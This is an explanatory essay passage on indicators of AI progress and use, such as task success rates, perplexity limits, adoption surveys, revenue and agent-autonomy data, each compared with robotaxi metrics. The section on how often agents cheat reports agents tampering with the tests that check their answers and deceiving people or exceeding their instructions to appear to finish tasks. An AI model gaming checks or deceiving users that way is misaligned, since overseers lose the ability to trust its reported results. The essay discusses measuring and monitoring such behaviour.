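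In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and that they completed 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Figures like these resemble a robotaxi company's remote assistance rate because they come from the system's actual work. But they depend on how the company picks its tasks, and no other company has to report the same figures.

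Models have done poorly on tests of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done hardly better than guessing. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

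*TASTE* resembles an open-loop driving test because it compares the model's choice with a human's, and a good researcher might disagree with the panel. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar weakness by June. When progress was easy to verify, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

### Training compute and perplexity

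Like investment in autonomous driving, training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an input that rises well before results appear. Regulators like it because they can measure it, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. But METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's speedup, so compute alone would not have predicted it.

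In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits on how fast companies advance. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average surprise over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token)

A lower prediction loss means a model predicts text better. A loss of 0.70 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.70), or about 50%, assuming natural logarithms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most new capabilities come from better prediction, so companies should compare their models' losses and use them to set shared safety standards. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he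 expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes limits that companies would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

OpenAI also published the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A model would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate but under seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on what to do at each limit.

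Companies can't yet compare their figures for surprise per token. OpenAI measured its models on its own codebase, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. If a passage has a total surprise of 70, a company that splits it into 100 tokens reports 0.70, while one that splits it into 130 reports 0.54, even though their models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would make the figures comparable if everyone used the same text.

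A harder problem is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code or solve science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit. Kaplan argued that such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

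Ivanov quantified the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier did (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Companies would probably also put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

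The closest match to perplexity in driving is open-loop error, which tracked closed-loop failures within one family of Waymo's models but not across designs. Perplexity likewise seems useful to a company forecasting its own next model, but much less useful for ranking rivals or for outsiders judging when a system can work unsupervised.

### Paper counts

The number of papers that researchers post each month on the preprint server arXiv is a poor guide to what the next AI model will be able to do. The total includes physics, mathematics and other subjects, and it can rise because people use AI to write papers, even if AI itself has not advanced. Annual counts of autonomous vehicle papers were no more helpful, because they included work on warehouse robots and reflected the general boom in deep learning.

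### How often agents cheat

Capability measures usually count successes, but some successes are fake. An agent that can't solve a problem may tamper with the test that checks its answer. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR checks for cheating and corrects the scores before it publishes a time horizon, but many benchmarks have no such review. METR's *Progress Report* found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

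Even a low rate of cheating matters over many tasks. If an agent cheated on 4% of its tasks, someone who gave it ten tasks would face about a one in three chance that it would cheat at least once.

Cheating rates resemble what disengagement reports were meant to be, a count of the times a system could not be trusted to continue alone. An AI company could lower its rate by training on tasks like the testers', just as a car company could lower its rate by choosing easier roads. But METR's own reviewers decide what counts as cheating in its tests, while each car company in California decided for itself what counted as a disengagement.

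## Indicators of AI use

Even a capability score corrected for cheating doesn't show how many people rely on the system. Surveys, company accounts and records of how people work with AI agents come closer to showing this. As before, the outcome to predict is people using a system's work without checking each piece of it. But most measures of use don't separate people who read every line of an answer from people who read none, much as a total of robotaxi rides can include rides with a safety driver.

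### How the question changes the answer

Around the start of 2026, estimates of AI use at work from American surveys ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on the question. The first two rows of the table come from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the third from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the last three from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, which reports a Gallup survey.

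| Question | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm use AI to produce goods or services? | about 10% | Late 2025 |
| Does the firm use AI in any business function? | 17% | Just after the change of wording |
| The same question, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Has your organisation integrated AI? | 41% | February 2026 |
| Do you use AI in your job at least a few times a year? | 50% | February 2026 |
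| Do you use it daily? | 13% | February 2026 |

In November 2025, the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI use to include marketing, administration and finance. The share of firms that said yes almost doubled immediately, although they had hardly changed what they were doing. Plotting the old and new series as one line would therefore show a boom in AI use that came from the rewording.

Weighting firms by number of employees matters because most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. Suppose one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of employees work for a firm that does. It's possible that few of those employees use it themselves.

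The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, as did 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. By December 2026 the Census figure had reached a quarter of firms, and more than 60% in computing and publishing, according to Fortune. Like the count of cities with a robotaxi service, this measure doesn't show the amount of use. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a firm whose agents write most of its software.

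Gallup's measure has the same weakness, but Gallup also asks how often people use AI. In August 2026, 53% of employees used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup. In the spring of 2025, those shares were 40%, 19% and 8%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The broadest share grew by a third while daily use doubled. Daily use is the better measure because the broadest share includes people who asked a chatbot only a few questions all year and don't depend on it.

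Nothing in either survey indicated that coding agents would start to work in December 2025. Daily use was 10% in August 2025 and 13% in February 2026, which looks like the same steady rise as before and after. The surveys also don't show which company's AI products people use.

### Plans, profits and job cuts

The Census Bureau's survey question on whether firms expect to use AI within six months has a clear lead time, and the answers can be checked against later use. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms expected to use AI at the start of 2025, and about the same share were using it by the end of June. Expectations have not always been this accurate. TechInformed describes research in which adoption first ran below firms' expectations, then above them, and came close only by late 2025. The researchers thought firms might be learning to judge their own plans, but wanted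 more years of data.

Firms' latest plans to use AI have predicted adoption reasonably well. Around the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. Use was still no higher than 20% in early May but reached a quarter by December, so firms were perhaps a few months too optimistic. A business gains nothing by exaggerating its plans to the Census Bureau, unlike a carmaker announcing a launch date. The closest equivalent in autonomous driving is Waymo's request to charge fares in a larger part of California, which predicted its San Diego launch but not how many rides people would take.

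Firms' plans about jobs were much less accurate than their plans to buy software. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who said AI had reduced their workforce over the past year was about half the share who had expected this a year earlier. The difference makes sense because buying software is easier than reorganising a company around it.

McKinsey also found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen in a year, although eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Developers in the METR trials misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to discount these personal estimates. But real time savings can also fail to raise profits if people spend the time on something else or competition lowers prices. In McKinsey's 2025 report, only about 6% of respondents attributed at least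 5% of their profit to AI, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*.

Profit is a lagging indicator, as crash records were for robotaxis. A flat profit figure in August 2026 is little evidence that agents don't help, because they had worked for only eight months.

### Revenue

Paying customers are harder to fake than survey answers, and AI companies' revenue has also been surprisingly easy to extrapolate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion by August 2025. This is growth of about 3.2 times a year, and Epoch projected more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. The same trend can be extended further. With *t* as the number of years since the end of 2023:

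revenue = $2 billion × 3.2^*t*

The reported figures, in billions of dollars, come from Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026), KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, and, for November, The Wall Street Journal.

| Date | Trend | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| End of February 2026 | 24.9 | 25 |
| September 2026 | 49 | almost 50 |
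| End of November 2026 | 59.5 | about 50 |

The trend for OpenAI's revenue stayed within 5% of the reported figures for more than a year. Revenue then hardly moved for two months, which left the trend 19% too high. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI told investors in October that it expected $70 billion by the end of the year. That would take 40% growth in December alone. The exponential curve for Waymo's rides became inaccurate much sooner than the OpenAI trend, probably because Waymo has to buy and maintain a car for every few rides an hour it adds.

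The $70 billion figure had already caused confusion. On 3 September OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On 29 September Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) corrected this to about $50 billion.

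OpenAI hadn't lost any customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell some of their services through cloud providers, which keep a share. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and $20 in expenses, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and both leave the company with $80. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a fair comparison.

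The choice of method can reverse the ranking of companies by revenue. Anthropic expected its annualised revenue to pass $65 billion in 2026, which is 30% more than one figure for OpenAI ($50 billion) but less than another ($70 billion). Google's place in the patent rankings depended just as heavily on who counted the patents.

Annualised figures can also differ from actual revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, a pace of $40 billion a year. This is below its annualised September rate, which applied to only the last of the three months. Mills notes that investors in listed companies will want actual revenue rather than an annualised figure.

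Revenue is the indicator of AI use most similar to paid robotaxi rides. It is a coincident indicator, and a company can't easily raise it without real customers. But it is a poor measure of supervision, because a fee for a chatbot whose answers people read looks the same in the accounts as a fee for an agent that nobody watches.

### Spending on data centres

Companies must build data centres before anyone can use them, so spending on them comes early. The Next Web reports that the five largest cloud companies were on track to spend more than $650 billion on capital projects in 2026. The Bank of England expected the largest of them to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and warned that the financing was becoming more complex and circular.

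OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $115 billion by their own counting methods, less than a fifth of that capital spending. The comparison is unfair to the cloud companies, because their buildings will last for years and they have many other customers. Google's cloud revenue grew 63% in the first quarter of 2026 and Amazon's grew 28%, but some of that growth came from AI companies paying for computing with money raised from investors, including cloud companies.

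Data-centre spending resembles Cruise's $5 billion credit line for vehicles. Both show that people with inside knowledge expect customers soon, but those people can be wrong. Computing capacity also sets an upper limit on AI use, just as the size of Waymo's fleet limits how many of its cars can carry passengers. Forecasters can use capacity to rule out some growth rates, but not to tell how much of it will be used.

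Long-term contracts are weaker evidence than spending. Mills reports that Anthropic has signed computing deals set to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Until the company pays for the capacity and uses it, these deals are evidence of planned use, like Waymo's order for up to 82,000 vehicles.

### Users and tokens

The number of ChatGPT users, like GM's Super Cruise mileage, shows little about whether AI can work alone. Token counts measure how much people use AI rather than how many people use it, but they include wasted work, just as Waymo's total mileage includes miles driven without passengers. An agent that reads a long file twenty times, or fails and starts again, uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. Companies can also raise their token counts by spending more. Udinmwen reports that some leading AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, which shows that somebody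 thinks the work is valuable but doesn't measure its actual value.

Even a company that can see all of its own traffic has trouble measuring use. Anthropic (2026) changed the methods of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its model Claude, because chat transcripts no longer fully captured that use. The change was probably an improvement, like the Census Bureau's new wording, but it makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

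### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. It has since published several such figures of its own. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% in September 2026 according to Anthropic's securities filing. The other figures come from KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

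| What Anthropic counted | Share | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | over 90% | September |
| Research work in which AI collaborated with people | over 90% | August |
| Research and development work that Claude led | 26% | August |
| Work that Claude did fully autonomously | none | August |

All four can be true at once, and any of them could be a headline. The measure in the last row is the closest to driverless miles. Claude leading a quarter of the work is more like a robotaxi service with a safety driver, where the machine drives and a person is there to step in.

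The 26% comes from a scale that Epoch AI developed. Epoch's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed tracking research automation task by task, modeled on O\*NET, the American government's database of what each occupation does. Epoch proposed this because forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure rather than what they care about. The approach is sensible, but Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much Claude does, and no outsider has repeated the exercise at another company.

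The figure had been 1% in March, so it doubled about once a month. At that pace it would have passed 100% in October, so a forecaster can't just extend the curve. The easiest tasks to hand over presumably went first, and Aurora's readiness measure shows how long the last few per cent can take.

Claude's share of code is a much weaker sign of progress. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it cheap to produce code of little value. Engineers also do many things besides writing code. If writing code takes a fraction *c* of their time and AI saves a fraction *s* of that, then:

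speedup = 1 / (1 − *cs*)

With *c* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.9, the speedup is 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Agents can now also do some of the other work, such as testing, so the true figure may be higher.

Anthropic's filing also reported that daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, but a forecast of progress based on lines of code would have been far off. Waymo's miles in California were a poor predictor of its rides for a similar reason.

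OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its milestone of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most two-to-four-hour tasks without help. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so its record of meeting goals is better than Ford's or Tesla's only if the definition is fair. OpenAI also warned that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

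Outsiders can run their own check by testing agents on paid jobs. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents projects that freelancers had already completed for money, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Coding agents improved sharply two months later, so that score is only a baseline. Companies can't choose the jobs, so the test is harder to game than figures for AI's share of their own work, but it covers only whole projects and misses the many smaller tasks that agents already do.

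### How often people step in

The best public data on supervision comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with other agents customers built on its models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

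Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble. A rising interruption rate can therefore mean that people trust the agent more. Waymo's worsening disengagement rate in 2021 was similarly misleading. The interruption rate can't be interpreted without knowing how much freedom users give the agent.

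Between August and December 2025, human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These are the most promising figures in the study because they combine less human help with better results. However, sessions vary in length, and Anthropic's staff are not typical customers.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as many new users joined. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people were not yet using all the autonomy the models could handle.

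Both changes began before December 2025, when Karpathy says coding agents became useful, so an outsider with the data might have noticed that something was happening. But Anthropic didn't publish the data until February 2026, the same month as Karpathy's post, which was too late to help a forecaster.

In Anthropic's data on customers' agents, 73% of actions seemed to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Software engineering accounted for almost half of all actions. A company could get a more impressive autonomy figure simply by making automatic approval the default.

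Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that in a typical session the user made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. Users who knew more about the subject got more work from each instruction. Robotaxi passengers need no such knowledge, but the number of people who can supervise agents well may limit adoption more than approval rates suggest.

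Anthropic also publishes a figure that resembles a safety record, the share of its agents' actions that automatic screens block. According to KSL, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August 2026, and the screens blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions. That is over 21,000 blocked out of more than a billion actions that month. The rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the screens miss things, so, like Cruise's perfect disengagement score in 2023, it isn't enough to establish safety.

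### What a quarterly report would contain

Nobody publishes the number of tasks that AI systems complete without a person checking the result. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says that evidence on AI's part in AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other companies could report the same figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. OpenAI has promised regular reports of unexpected behaviour by its models and began with six.

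These are good steps, but companies can stop reporting when the numbers turn bad, whereas Waymo has to keep reporting to California every quarter. A similar report for AI agents might look like this.

| California collects | Counterpart for AI agents | Who has the data now |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides | Tasks that took effect before any person checked them, by type of work | Mostly the customer |
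| Miles with and without a rider | Computing spent on work that people kept and on work they threw away | The developer knows the total, the customer knows what it kept |
| Stops that needed remote help | Times a person stepped in, per 1,000 tasks | The developer, for its own products |
| Collisions | Errors that caused a loss, and how long they took to reverse | Nobody has a full record |

The main obstacle is in the right-hand column. Waymo builds the software and runs the cars, so it can fill in the whole form. Anthropic sells its models to thousands of businesses, can't reliably link their separate requests into sessions, and doesn't know whether someone reviews an agent's work afterwards. A rule that covered only AI developers would miss the most important row, so businesses that use agents would have to report too.

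Software would be the easiest place to start, because the systems that store code already record who approved each change and when. A regulator could count changes that went live with no human approval, which leaves less room for interpretation than California's old question of whether a driver needed to take over. The count would still miss changes that people approved without reading, which will probably become more common as people come to trust agents.
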